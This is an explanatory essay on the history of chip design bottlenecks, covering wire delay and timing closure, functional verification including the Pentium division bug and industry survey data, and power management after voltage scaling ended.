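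Designers can shorten the delay with repeaters, which are gates that divide a wire into segments and drive each one separately. Dividing a wire into three equal segments cuts its own delay to a third, because each segment has a ninth of the original delay. For the 10 mm wire in the newer process, the total falls from about 940 ps to 550 ps, counting one gate delay per segment.

With well-spaced repeaters, delay grows only in proportion to length. Ho and colleagues calculate about 55 ps per millimetre for the widest wires at 0.18 µm, and 80 ps at a projected 0.035 µm. Crossing 10 mm would take 6 gate delays in the first process and about 46 in the second. Repeaters thus keep long wires from becoming much slower in absolute terms, but the wires still fall behind the gates, which keep getting faster. Repeaters also take up space among the other cells, and a synthesis program can't determine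 where to put them without information about which wires will be long.

### The loop between synthesis and layout

Engineers synthesized each block with a wire-load model until the timing analyzer reported no negative slack. Layout software placed and routed the gates. An extraction program then calculated the resistance and capacitance of the actual wires, and the analyzer ran again with these values. Some paths that had passed now failed. To repair them, engineers used stronger gates, inserted buffers, or restructured the logic so that late signals passed through fewer gates. They then had to lay out the new netlist, which changed the wires, and repeat the extraction and timing analysis.

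The cycle of timing fixes was not guaranteed to end, because each fix could cause new problems. A stronger gate has larger inputs, which slow down the gate before it. A new buffer takes up room and may push other cells apart. If engineers synthesized the block again using the measured wires, the program might choose different gates, and the measurements would then describe wires that no longer existed. Pedram attributes the problem to a mismatch between the tools. Synthesis could change a circuit's timing greatly but had poor information about wires, while layout had good information about wires but could not change the gates.

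On large chips, design teams also had to iterate between blocks. Before layout, they divided the clock period among the blocks and the wires joining them. If a block got too much time, it wasted slack that another block needed. Bryant and colleagues warn that moving slack between blocks from one round to the next was very difficult on large designs, and that schemes for doing so could oscillate without settling.

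Few published accounts give the number of rounds. TechOnLine's *Current Chip Design Flow is Flawed*, a trade article in circulation by 2003, reports 26 weeks of design time for a benchmark chip of four million gates. Each round took over 27 hours of computing, and teams typically needed 6 to 10 rounds. Moving one seven-gigabyte file of wire data from the extraction program to the timing analyzer took 22 hours. Ten rounds would take only about 11 days of computing, so most of the 26 weeks must have gone to other work, probably including decisions about what to change. The article argues for integrated tools, so the example may have been chosen because it was unflattering.

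*The Implementation of Two Multiprocessor DSPs* (2001), a case study of two signal-processing chips, warns that layout can easily use up the time a team saves through fast RTL design and synthesis, because inaccurate wire models often lead to long periods of timing closure.

These accounts show that the loop was a serious problem, but not that it was the limiting stage. Bryant and colleagues devote a long section to timing closure, yet they name verification as the most significant bottleneck in bringing a reliable SoC to market. So timing closure may have been a severe problem in the 1990s but never the largest one.

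### The dispute over wires

A well-known graph in the chip industry's 1997 roadmap was misleading, according to Ho and colleagues. It showed gate delay falling and wire delay rising steeply as processes shrank, and some researchers concluded that conventional wiring had no future. The graph's "gates" were single transistors with nothing to drive, which took 5 ps at 0.18 µm, while a realistic gate took about 90 ps. The graph also kept wire length fixed, although most wires shorten as a design shrinks.

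In *Rethinking deep-submicron circuit design* (1999), Sylvester and Keutzer argued that wire delay need not increase if designers built chips from modules. They expected existing methods to be good enough for modules of up to about 50,000 gates, and the global wires connecting the modules to become the new problem. Sylvester worked at Synopsys, which sold synthesis tools and had an interest in keeping existing methods in use.

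Later calculations by Ho and colleagues mostly support this argument for wires inside modules. Under optimistic assumptions, a wire spanning a block of 50,000 gates keeps pace with the gates down to about 0.05 µm. Under pessimistic assumptions, it becomes four times slower relative to the gates, but this takes six process generations. In both cases, global wires fall behind the gates much faster.

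However, the design team's work can still increase when the physics within each module stays the same, because the number of modules keeps growing. Ho and colleagues use the term "wire exceptions" for wires so much longer than predicted that someone has to deal with them individually, work measured in designer days. Suppose each module of 50,000 gates produces ten exceptions and each takes a day to fix. A chip of 200,000 gates then needs 40 days of repairs, and a chip of four million gates needs 800. The repair time grows 20-fold because the larger chip has 20 times as many modules, even though each module is no harder to design than before.

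If modules stay at 50,000 gates while chips grow, an increasing share of the wiring runs between modules, where wire-load models fail. Letting modules grow with the chip makes the models fail inside them too. A paper by Bryant, Keutzer and colleagues describes this dilemma and adds that the long wires between blocks are often part of the slowest paths.

Sylvester and Keutzer were therefore right about where the problem was, and the roadmap was right that wires would force design methods to change. Predictions that global wires would limit clock speed were less accurate, because designers of fast processors gave long connections extra clock cycles. The Alpha 21264, for instance, split its integer circuits into two clusters and allowed an extra cycle for communication between them.

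### Physical synthesis

The main remedy was to choose gates and their positions together, an approach called physical synthesis. IBM's version, Placement-Driven Synthesis, combined the company's synthesis and placement software with its timing analyzer, EinsTimer. It began with ordinary synthesis but started placement as early as possible. The program divided the chip into a few large regions and assigned the logic to them, which gave a rough length for each wire. It then used these lengths to restructure the logic, divided the regions into smaller ones, and repeated the process.

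Ordinary synthesis inserted buffers according to which gates were connected. IBM's program also had approximate gate positions, so it could work back along a wire's planned route from the receiving gates to the source and search for the best places to put buffers. On large chips, several computers each loaded the whole design. Each one picked a block with poor slack, locked it so the others couldn't change it, and improved it while treating the surrounding blocks as fixed.

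Physical synthesis reduced the guesswork but didn't eliminate it, because placement alone doesn't show whether a wire will have to go around a memory or which metal layer it will use. Bryant and colleagues noted that the product of resistance and capacitance per micrometre could differ by a factor of more than 100 between the lowest and highest layers. They were also unsure whether methods that alternate between changing the logic and adjusting the placement would converge.

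Users and sellers of these tools disagreed about the results. Santarini, Jilla and colleagues, in *Whither (or Wither?) ASIC Handoff?*, collected statements for a 2002 conference panel on how designers should hand over their work to chip manufacturers. Sandeep Khanna of Synopsys wrote that physical synthesis was eliminating the painful rounds between synthesis and routing. Kamalesh Ruparel of Cisco, a customer, agreed that it had displaced wire-load models. But he wrote that engineers now had to plan wiring, power and clocks weeks before the RTL was final and check the routed design for electrical interference, and that this work had increased the number of rounds.

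One cause of the interference is the capacitance between neighbouring wires. Its effect on a wire is up to twice the normal amount when the neighbours switch in the opposite direction, and almost zero when they switch in the same direction. A wire's delay therefore depends on its neighbours' signals as well as its own length. Physical synthesis solved much of the original problem just as this one was becoming important. Ruparel's account of the number of rounds is probably more reliable than Khanna's, since Khanna's company was selling the remedy.

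Integrated suites went further and put synthesis, placement, routing and timing analysis into one system with shared data. One benefit was that this eliminated transfers like the 22-hour one in the TechOnLine example. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors called for such suites, and its cost model includes a productivity gain from them. The roadmap also advised the industry to avoid iteration between levels of design, but accepted that integrated tools would often only make iteration less painful.

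### The share of synthesis in the problem

Smaller processes and larger chips were a more immediate cause of the 1990s loop than synthesis was. IBM used synthesis in production from 1982, but Darringer and colleagues date the shift of delay from gates to wires to the mid-1990s. If synthesis alone had caused the loop, the loop should have appeared about a decade earlier. Timing trouble also predates automated logic design, as Intel's difficulties with the 286 show.

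Still, the division of labour that came with synthesis determined the form of the problem. A program chose the gates without seeing the layout, and often one company did the synthesis and another the layout. An engineer designing both the circuit and its layout by hand could account for long wires from the beginning. Slow wires would have made this engineer's work harder too, but would not have invalidated a finished netlist in the same way.

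Without synthesis, teams would have had to design millions of gates by hand, and logic design would probably have remained the limiting stage for chips that large. Many of those chips, with their global wires, would never have been built. Synthesis therefore contributed to the timing problem both by making larger chips practical and by relying on an assumption about wires that later stopped being true. Long wires would have become slow relative to gates anyway, but synthesis is a large part of why this led to repeated redesign.

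This is the third mechanism from the opening section, in which an automated stage becomes a problem again because a simplification stops being true. Better tools let designers recover some of the lost time without going back to designing gates by hand.

### Timing closure on recent chips

*New Game, New Goal Posts*, Kahng's 2015 survey of the previous decade, called timing closure the most critical phase of turning an SoC design into a layout, because a chip that doesn't meet its timing can't go to manufacture. Kahng gives the example of a three-week final pass, which leaves time for five three-day rounds of analysis and repair.

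By then, timing closure was hard largely because a chip had to meet its timing under so many conditions. Engineers check timing separately for each combination of operating mode, voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation, and a complex SoC can have hundreds of these combinations. Gates and wires respond differently to these conditions. On a 20-nanometre process, raising the supply voltage from 0.7 to 1.2 volts might halve a gate's delay but shortens the delay of a 100 µm wire by only about 2%. Different paths are therefore critical at different voltages, and fixing a path under one condition can cause a failure under another.

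Engineers also used to begin their repairs by replacing slow cells with faster versions, which left the layout unchanged. At 20 nanometres and below, the factory's rules set a minimum width for areas of the same transistor type. A narrow cell may break these rules if it differs from both its neighbours, so changing its type can force the software to move cells and reroute wires. This link between repair and placement comes from manufacturing limits and has little to do with synthesis.

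Many chips now contain circuits that monitor the chip's speed and raise the voltage when it runs too slowly. This makes timing closure easier because engineers can design for typical silicon instead of the slowest chip the factory might produce.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Timing Closure Issues Resurface* describes timing problems as recurring about once a decade. Tools and methods kept them under control from the 130-nanometre process until 10 and 7 nanometres, when they became a major challenge again. Semiconductor Engineering's *Timing Closure Intensifies At 7/5nm* reports that the physical effects are largely familiar but have grown large enough to reduce the share of working chips as well as their speed. The roadmap had advised the industry in 2001 to avoid iteration, but Kahng's *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation* (2018) still described single-pass chip design as a "long-held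 dream".

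## Functional verification, from the Pentium division bug to the 2026 survey

Static timing analysis can cover a million signal paths with little work because only the latest arrival at each gate matters. Checking what a chip does has no equally general shortcut, because the chip's response to an input depends on everything it has stored, and the number of possible stored states grows much faster than the size of the chip.

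### Why checking outgrows designing

A circuit with n storage bits has up to 2ⁿ states, so each extra bit doubles the maximum, though a designer may need only one more line of RTL to add it. Siemens (2026), which sells verification tools, announced with the chip company Nvidia that their equipment had captured trillions of cycles of an unfinished design in days. One trillion is about 2⁴⁰, and each cycle reaches at most one new state, so a trillion cycles could cover most of the states of a circuit with 40 storage bits. With 80 bits, the same run would cover at most one state in 1.2 trillion. Equipment a thousand times faster would add only ten bits to the size of circuit that engineers could test completely, and Intel's 486 had 65,536 bits in its cache alone.

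State counts exaggerate the difficulty of verification, because a chip never reaches many of its states and behaves the same way in many others. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, no known method could verify some circuits with fewer than a hundred storage elements, while engineers could easily verify others with thousands.

Even if nobody tried to cover every state, verification would outgrow design, because the number of possible interactions between blocks grows faster than the number of blocks. If engineers write each block separately, going from 10 blocks to 20 doubles the design work. But the number of pairs to check rises from 45 to 190, and the number of groups of three rises nearly tenfold.

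### What each method leaves unchecked

Suppose a block loses a message only when its queue is full, the sender cancels and a power-down request arrives, all in the same cycle. An engineer writing tests by hand will miss this fault unless they think of that combination.

Constrained-random simulation can reach cases that no engineer thought of. A program generates random inputs within rules set by the engineers, and compares the design's outputs with those of a reference model, a separate program that computes the expected outputs. If each of the three events happens independently in one cycle out of 1,000, they coincide on average once in a billion cycles. If the engineers change the rules to make each happen in one cycle out of ten, they coincide once in 1,000 cycles. Engineers still have to guess which events to make common, and the comparison misses any mistake that the design and the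 reference model share. The method works well on blocks and subsystems but does not scale to a whole large chip, according to Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015).

Coverage measures how much of the design the tests have exercised. Code coverage records which lines of the RTL have run, and functional coverage counts how many situations on a list have occurred. If the list has separate entries for the full queue, the cancellation and the power-down request, coverage can reach 100% even if the three never coincide. Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 events have about a million combinations. A covered situation may also have produced a wrong result that nobody checked. ITRS therefore separates coverage of behaviour from coverage of bugs, and treats bug coverage as the important one. Engineers who test for manufacturing defects have a model of typical defects, but in 2001 there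 was no such model for design errors.

An assertion is a rule written into the design, such as "a full queue never accepts a message". The simulator reports a violation in the cycle where it happens, which may be thousands of cycles before a wrong output appears. This makes faults easier to trace, but the simulator checks the rule only in the cases it runs.

Formal property checking tries to prove such a rule for every legal sequence of inputs, which is possible because it works on large sets of states together instead of visiting them individually. The proof covers only the rules that someone wrote down and the inputs that someone declared legal. If an engineer wrongly assumes that senders never cancel when the queue is full, the proof will be valid but the fault will remain in the design. The programs also depend on rules of thumb that work for some designs and fail for others. ITRS notes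 that even an expert often can't predict whether a proof attempt will finish.

Emulation loads the design into reprogrammable hardware, which runs it several orders of magnitude faster than software simulation. Engineers can boot an operating system on the design before the chip exists. But an emulator still tries one sequence of inputs at a time, so the added speed makes it possible to test only a few more input bits exhaustively.

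Large projects use formal property checking and emulation the most. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) reports that 55% of projects with more than 80 million gates used formal property checking and 47% used emulation, compared with 26% and 12% of projects with fewer than a million gates. Its author, Harry Foster, is chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA.

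In the same survey, verification engineers on chip projects spent 41% of their time debugging, which means tracing a wrong result to its cause, and 24% writing tests and running simulations. By Amdahl's formula, a tool that wrote and ran all the tests instantly would make these engineers only 1.3 times as productive.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers when a Pentium computer gave results that disagreed with those of older machines. He traced the error to the processor's division circuit and made it public in October. In the best-known example, which came from the engineer Tim Coe, the Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

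The Pentium divided much as people do on paper, one digit at a time, but in base 4. At each step it chose a digit, subtracted that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied what was left by four. The digits could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Negative digits allowed later steps to correct a choice that was slightly too high, but such corrections have a limit. The most that all later digits together can contribute, as a fraction of the divisor, is

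2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3

After each subtraction, then, the remainder must lie within two-thirds of the divisor on either side of zero.

The circuit looked up each digit of the quotient in a table, using the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. The table had 2,048 positions, of which 1,066 were needed. Five of these contained 0 instead of 2. They were used when the remainder was close to its maximum, 8/3 of the divisor. The circuit should then have subtracted twice the divisor, leaving a remainder of about 2/3 of the divisor, the most that later digits could correct. Because it subtracted nothing, the remainder stayed at about four times that limit, and the result was wrong.

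Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would give a wrong result. If a division takes 40 cycles and a full-chip simulation runs at an assumed 1,000 cycles per second, simulating nine billion divisions takes more than 11 years. A finished Pentium running at 60 megahertz could do them in 100 minutes. Intel's engineers had found the error by the summer of 1994, over a year after the chip went on sale.

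Engineers can instead prove the table correct one position at a time. For each position, they have to show that the digit keeps the remainder within the limit for every remainder and divisor that lead there. This takes at most 2,048 checks, although the real circuit complicates them by using an approximate remainder. In a 1996 paper, Randal Bryant showed that Intel could have found the wrong entries automatically this way. His method could handle a single step of the division, but the whole divider was too large for it.

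Intel said a faulty script had dropped entries while copying a correct table into the hardware. Ken Shirriff examined the Pentium's table under a microscope in 2024 and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. He concluded instead that someone had miscalculated the table's upper boundary. Formal comparison, which Intel already used on the Pentium's schematics, can catch a copying error but not a table that was wrong from the start.

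Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed accurate division. It argued that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers and had a competing processor, estimated that heavy users would encounter it once every 24 days, and stopped shipping the machines. In December Intel agreed to replace any affected chip on request and set aside $475 million for the cost.

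The loss gave manufacturers a strong reason to prove their arithmetic correct. AMD, Intel's main competitor, worked with the logicians J Moore and Matt Kaufmann on a computer-checked proof that its K5 processor divided correctly. By the time Intel released the Core i7 in 2008, its engineers were using formal proof in place of much of the testing of the units that execute instructions.

Arithmetic suits this approach because the correct result of a division can be stated briefly and exactly, which is not true of the correct behaviour of most of a chip. The ITRS considered theorem proving too slow and expensive for most SoCs, but worthwhile for difficult parts of processors that sell in very large numbers.

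### Verification staff and project time

The 2001 ITRS counted two verification engineers for every designer on microprocessor projects and warned of a "show-stopping barrier" unless verification improved greatly. It doubted that engineers could verify the designs expected after 2007 without first making those designs easier to check. The industry built much larger chips after 2007, so either the warning was too pessimistic or verification methods improved more than expected.

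Foster's 2009 slides, *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?*, illustrate the gap with assumed growth rates. The number of transistors on a chip doubles every 1.5 years, the amount of logic engineers can design every two years, and the amount they can verify every 2.5 years. Over ten years, transistors would multiply by about 100, design capacity by 32 and verification capacity by 16, so the share of their design capacity that engineers could verify would halve. The slide also lists verification growth as 25% a year, but doubling every 2.5 years requires 32%. At 25%, verification capacity would multiply by only about nine in ten years.

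Measurements come mainly from a survey that Wilson Research Group conducts for Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, usually every two years. It began in 2007 and was modelled on two surveys by Collett International Research in 2002 and 2004. Participants report what share of a project's time goes into verification, how many engineers work on verification at the peak, and how far ahead of or behind schedule the project finished. They also report how many manufacturing rounds the chip needed before production and which kinds of flaw contributed to the extra rounds, called respins. Siemens publishes the results in numbered instalments and reuses the same titles from one survey to the next.

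The survey does not directly ask how much effort goes into verification. Siemens' *Part 3*, on the 2022 results, explains that so many articles open by saying verification takes seventy percent of the effort that participants would repeat that number.

Effort can still be estimated, because Foster's 2020 slides include the size of each team and the share of their time that designers spend on verification. The estimate, in the last row of the table, is the number of designers multiplied by that share, plus the number of verification engineers, all divided by the total number of both.

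| Chip projects, averages | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers at peak | 10.1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Verification engineers at peak | 11.0 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| Designers' time spent on verification | 53% | 47% | 46% | 47% |
| Verification's share of project time | 57% | 54% | 53% | 56% |
| Verification's share of these engineers' time (calculated) | 78% | 75% | 74% | 75% |

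The calculation is rough, since it uses peak numbers and leaves out layout and software staff, but its result is close to the seventy percent that Siemens was trying to keep out of the answers. Verification looks much larger when measured by effort than by project time.

Both measures were nearly flat from 2014 to 2020. Siemens' *Part 8*, on the 2016 results, concluded that the industry "isn't getting any worse" in the project time it spends on verification, although designs kept growing. The main increase came earlier. In 2007, an average project had 7.8 designers and 4.8 verification engineers at its peak. From then until 2014, the number of verification engineers grew 12.6% a year, compared with 3.8% for designers, according to Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2018 results.

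These figures allow a partial test of Foster's assumed rates. If the rates describe output per engineer, teams would need about 7% more verification engineers per designer every year to check everything they design. The actual ratio rose by 8% to 9% a year from 2007 to 2014, and by less than 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2020. The assumed rates fit the first period far better than the second.

Verification's share grew before 2014 because its staff more than doubled, which suggests that verification work grew faster than the chips did. Design work wasn't shrinking, since the number of designers also rose. Synthesis can't explain the growth either, because most companies had adopted it long before. Part of the growth may have been companies catching up. Siemens takes it as a sign that they had underestimated how much verification they needed.

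Projects also differ widely from these averages. The two-to-one ratio of 2001 was for microprocessor teams, while the average project of 2007 still had more designers than verification engineers, so the two figures do not show a trend. Siemens' *Part 8*, on the 2022 results, puts the average ratio at about one to one but notes that five to one is not unusual for processors. The share of project time spent on verification ranges from small, when most blocks are already verified, to large, when many are new.

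### The fall in first-silicon success

For about 20 years, roughly 30% of chip projects went into production from their first manufacturing round. Siemens' *Part 12*, on the 2022 results, called that year's 24% the lowest value on record, but the next two surveys found much lower shares.

| Survey | Participants, including FPGA projects | Recruitment | First-silicon success | Chip projects behind schedule |
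|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,492 | Industry lists | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 980 | Industry lists | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 597 | Sample provider | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 604 | Sample provider | 5% | Most |

According to Siemens EDA, 320 of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey worked on chips. The other 284 worked on FPGAs, which need no respins because customers can reconfigure them after manufacture. Five percent of the chip group is 16 people. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 14.4% in 2024. But the margin of error doesn't account for differences in who agreed to take part.

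#### A changed sample

Until 2022, Wilson Research recruited survey participants from industry lists, which included members of Verification Academy, Siemens's training website. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that since 2024 a sample provider has supplied the participants, who must show relevant experience. The wording of the questions did not change, but the new group seems to include more people responsible for whole systems, who may know about failures that a block designer never sees. Siemens therefore advises against exact comparisons between results from before and after the change.

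Published descriptions of the 2024 survey sample are inconsistent. Verification Academy's 2024 *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* describes a random sample drawn from several industry lists, as in earlier years. Participants also skipped some questions unusually often in 2024, while in 2026 no more than about 10% skipped any question.

The mix of participants changed too. India supplied 24% of them in Foster's 2020 slides but only 11% in 2024, according to Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*. In 2026 an especially large number worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify.

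A new sample can't explain the entire decline, however. Only the drop from 24% to 14% spans the change in recruitment, since the rate also fell from 32% to 24% before it and from 14% to 5% after it. First-silicon success has probably fallen, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

The sponsor also has an interest in the result, since companies that worry about respins buy verification tools. Siemens keeps its customer list out of the sample, but the Verification Academy members on the earlier lists had some connection with the company. However, the sponsor published reassuring results in 2016 and 2018, which makes deliberate alarmism less likely.

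#### What goes wrong in the first round

Logic and functional flaws have remained the most common contributor to respins, but they are a poor explanation for the decline in first-silicon success. Siemens' *Part 12*, on the 2018 results, found that both functional and clocking flaws had become less common since 2012. It attributed the decline to signal paths that were too slow or too fast, voltage drops in the power wiring, and connections between analog and digital circuits.

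In 2020, 41% of respins involved tuning analog circuits, far more than in earlier surveys. Siemens' *Part 12* (2021) adds that safety features contributed to 11% and security features to 10%. Participants could name more than one flaw, so the full set of percentages adds up to more than 100. Analog flaws also occurred in older processes. Only about 16% of the cases involved processes of 7 nanometres or below, and some involved processes of 150 nanometres or larger.

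Clarke reports that by 2024 functional errors were stable or falling as a cause, while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were rising. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* lists firmware, power, clocking and timing among the other contributors. RTL simulation can reveal many of these faults only partly or not at all. First-silicon success therefore depends on more than functional verification, and a low success rate doesn't by itself show that verification is the limiting stage.

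Functional flaws usually come from design errors and from specifications that are incomplete, incorrect or still changing. A better simulator helps little when the specification is wrong, because engineers write the tests from the same document.

#### Too little verification

The best evidence that teams verify too little comes from 2014, when 27% of designs with fewer than 5 million gates succeeded in the first round, compared with 34% of designs with more than 80 million. If size alone determined the outcome, the large designs should have done worse. Projects with small designs had fewer verification engineers per designer and used less coverage, assertions and constrained-random simulation, which Siemens suggests might be one reason for their failures. Small designs may also differ in other ways, for example by having more analog circuitry or less experienced teams.

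Schedules have also become tighter. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Matt Graham of Cadence, an EDA company, describes chipmakers that have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, says that on project after project he has found, within two or three weeks, error cases the designers had run out of time to test. Both companies sell help with this problem, but their explanation would also account for the greater share of late projects.

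#### Harder systems

Verification Academy reports that 97% of chip projects in 2026 contained at least one embedded processor. The figure in Foster's 2020 slides was 68%, although the change of sample weakens the comparison. Software running on an embedded processor can put the chip into situations that the hardware team never tested.

Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that the kind of difficulty has changed. A product can fail even when each block is correct, coverage has reached its target, formal proofs have succeeded and software starts in emulation. Some faults arise only when firmware, power control and a real workload interact, and a different team may have checked each of these. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that AI accelerator workloads also introduce unpredictable behaviour that engineers don't yet know how to describe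 exactly.

Growing complexity alone is a weak explanation for the 2024 result, because chips also became more complex during the 20 years when the success rate stayed near 30%. Something must have made complexity outgrow the methods for handling it, but the survey has no independent measure of difficulty to show this. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, leading-edge designs are also unlikely to be the cause, since there are too few of them.

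#### New chip designers and planned respins

Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands now design chips that they used to buy. In Siemens's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster writes that the decline in first-silicon success is especially pronounced among them. They lack long experience with the unusual cases that ruin a chip, and companies used to correcting software after release tend to see verification as overhead. Foster gives no separate success rate for them and adds that established chipmakers are struggling too. The article ends by recommending Siemens's tools and training.

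Some respins are also deliberate. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. A team with the money for another round may reasonably tape out before it finishes verification, because a real chip can run in minutes tests that would take a simulator years. A failed first round then partly reflects a choice to finish verifying on silicon. This option suits large companies with money and urgent deadlines, and AI accelerator projects often have both.

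Foster considers a shortage of engineers, poor methods, schedule pressure, larger designs and insufficient automation, and doubts that the data support any single cause. That doubt is reasonable, because each group of participants answers the survey only once, while several conditions are changing together, so the survey can't separate their effects. Separating them would require tracking the same companies over several chips and counting planned respins separately.

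### Half of project time as a measure of the limit

Verification took 57% of project time in 2014, 56% in 2020 and 49% in 2026. If the stages ran one after another, eliminating verification would make a project about twice as fast, and this potential gain has not grown since 2014.

However, time spent on verification can stay constant while the need for it grows, because a team can tape out with the work unfinished. In Foster's 2020 survey, participants could answer that they sign off a design when the project plan says so, "regardless of status". Suppose a chip needs 50 weeks of verification and gets them in a 100-week project. The next chip needs 100 weeks of verification, but the market still allows only 50. Verification takes half of each project, yet the second team would gain much more from faster verification. Its missing 50 weeks appear in the survey as respins, or as faults that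 customers find, and each respin adds weeks of manufacturing.

From 2014 to 2020, project time, staff ratios and first-silicon success were all fairly steady, so verification was probably keeping pace with design. The strongest evidence that verification increasingly limited chip design comes from before 2014, when companies hired far more verification engineers, and from since 2020, when more first chips failed. The evidence since 2020 is weaker because the sample changed and many of the added failures involve analog circuits, power or firmware.

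## Power management after voltage scaling ended

For about 30 years, a design team whose chip used too much power could count on the next manufacturing process to help, because smaller transistors needed less energy for each operation. In the early 2000s, supply voltages nearly stopped falling, and each new process helped much less. Engineers then had to save power through design, and some of the extra work this created was in verification.

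### Switching power and leakage

A chip spends switching power on charging and discharging its wires and transistor inputs as signals change:

switching power = αCV²f

C is the chip's total capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency, and α the fraction of the capacitance that charges in an average cycle. Voltage is squared because a higher voltage moves more charge and gives each unit of charge more energy. IBM's *Power Tutorial* (2005) derives an energy of ½CV² for each change of a signal, so a rise and a fall together use CV². A chip with 100 nanofarads of capacitance, a tenth of which charges in an average cycle, uses 30 watts at 3 gigahertz and 1 volt, and 43 watts at the same frequency and 1.2 volts.

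Leakage is the current that flows through transistors that are switched off. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops, but it never reaches zero. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues estimate in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that raising the threshold by 160 millivolts cuts leakage a hundredfold, or tenfold for every 80 millivolts. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.28 volts therefore multiplies leakage by about 32. The 80-millivolt figure depends mainly on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor.

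### The end of voltage scaling

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out rules for shrinking transistors. If engineers divide every dimension and voltage by the same factor κ, capacitance and delay fall by a factor of κ. Each circuit's power and area both fall by a factor of κ², so the power per square millimetre stays the same. The IBM team tested the rules by building transistors a fifth of the usual size, and the measured currents and threshold voltages scaled as predicted.

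The table applies this reasoning to one manufacturing generation, which typically multiplies lengths by 0.7. Values are relative to the previous generation, and the clock speeds up only as much as the transistors do.

| | Voltage × 0.7 | Voltage × 0.85 | Voltage unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
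| Switching power per transistor | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Switching power per square millimetre | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

With a constant voltage, power density doubles every generation and is more than eight times as high after three.

Sources differ on how closely real chips followed the first column. IBM says voltage actually scaled by a factor of 0.85 per generation. Horowitz and colleagues find that voltage fell roughly in proportion to transistor size, from 5 volts in the 0.5 µm process to about 1.3 volts in the 130 nm process. But they say power density still rose about 30-fold, mainly because designers doubled clock frequency each generation, when faster transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of only 1.4. Processors were therefore getting hotter well before voltage scaling ended.

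Supply voltage stopped falling because the transistor's threshold voltage could not fall further without excessive leakage. With the threshold fixed, lowering the supply voltage saves energy but makes the chip slower. Dennard and colleagues had noted in 1974 that a transistor's behaviour below the threshold does not scale. The insulating layer under the gate also leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). A new insulating material reduced this gate leakage from 2007 but could not change the limit on threshold voltage.

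Designers accept some leakage deliberately, because a lower threshold voltage increases leakage but lets a chip reach the same speed at a lower supply voltage, which saves switching power. Horowitz and colleagues put the best compromise at a leakage of about 30% of switching power, but anything from 20% to 100% raises energy use by less than 10%, so high leakage is not a sign of careless design.

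### The cancellation of Tejas

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its Prescott version of the Pentium 4, together with a server processor called Jayhawk. CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* reports that Tejas would have drawn around 100 watts. Paul Otellini, Intel's president, confirmed that Intel changed its plans because of "thermal considerations" and said it would otherwise have run into a "power wall". He added that a company could not ship 150-watt desktop processors.

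Intel spokesperson Bill Kircos told IT World Canada that engineering and manufacturing difficulties had nothing to do with the decision to cancel Tejas. According to eWeek, he argued that customers would not want to standardize on Tejas if dual-core chips were about to replace it. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reports that Intel moved those dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months, and links the cancellation to the power consumption of fast processors on the 90-nanometre process.

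Otellini's account is more convincing, because a company president has little reason to invent a technical problem. The two explanations are also compatible, since power was a major reason dual-core chips were attractive. Suppose one core is replaced by two that each run at half the frequency, and the slower clock allows the voltage to fall by 20%. The pair has twice the capacitance, so its switching power is 2 × 0.8² × ½, or 64% of the original, for the same number of operations. The saving depends on software that keeps both cores busy, and writing that software became a problem for programmers.

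The reported 100 watts was probably not decisive by itself. doc.surf's *Tejas and Jayhawk*, a copy of a wiki article and so a weak source, lists one of Intel's early dual-core desktop chips at 95 watts. It also casts doubt on whether Intel ever taped out Tejas. If it didn't, nobody measured a working chip. Otellini's 150-watt figure suggests that Intel was more worried about how much power chips would use if clock speeds kept rising.

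### Low-power techniques

Horowitz and colleagues calculated in 2005 that the average energy per gate had to halve each generation if chips kept their size and total power. Smaller capacitances would provide a factor of 1.4, and the remaining factor of 1.4 had to come from lower voltages, gates that switched less often, or smaller chips. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Design* (2007) called this problem a "power management gap", because power had to stay flat while logic grew exponentially. Four techniques for closing the gap became common, and each gave designers something new to specify and check.

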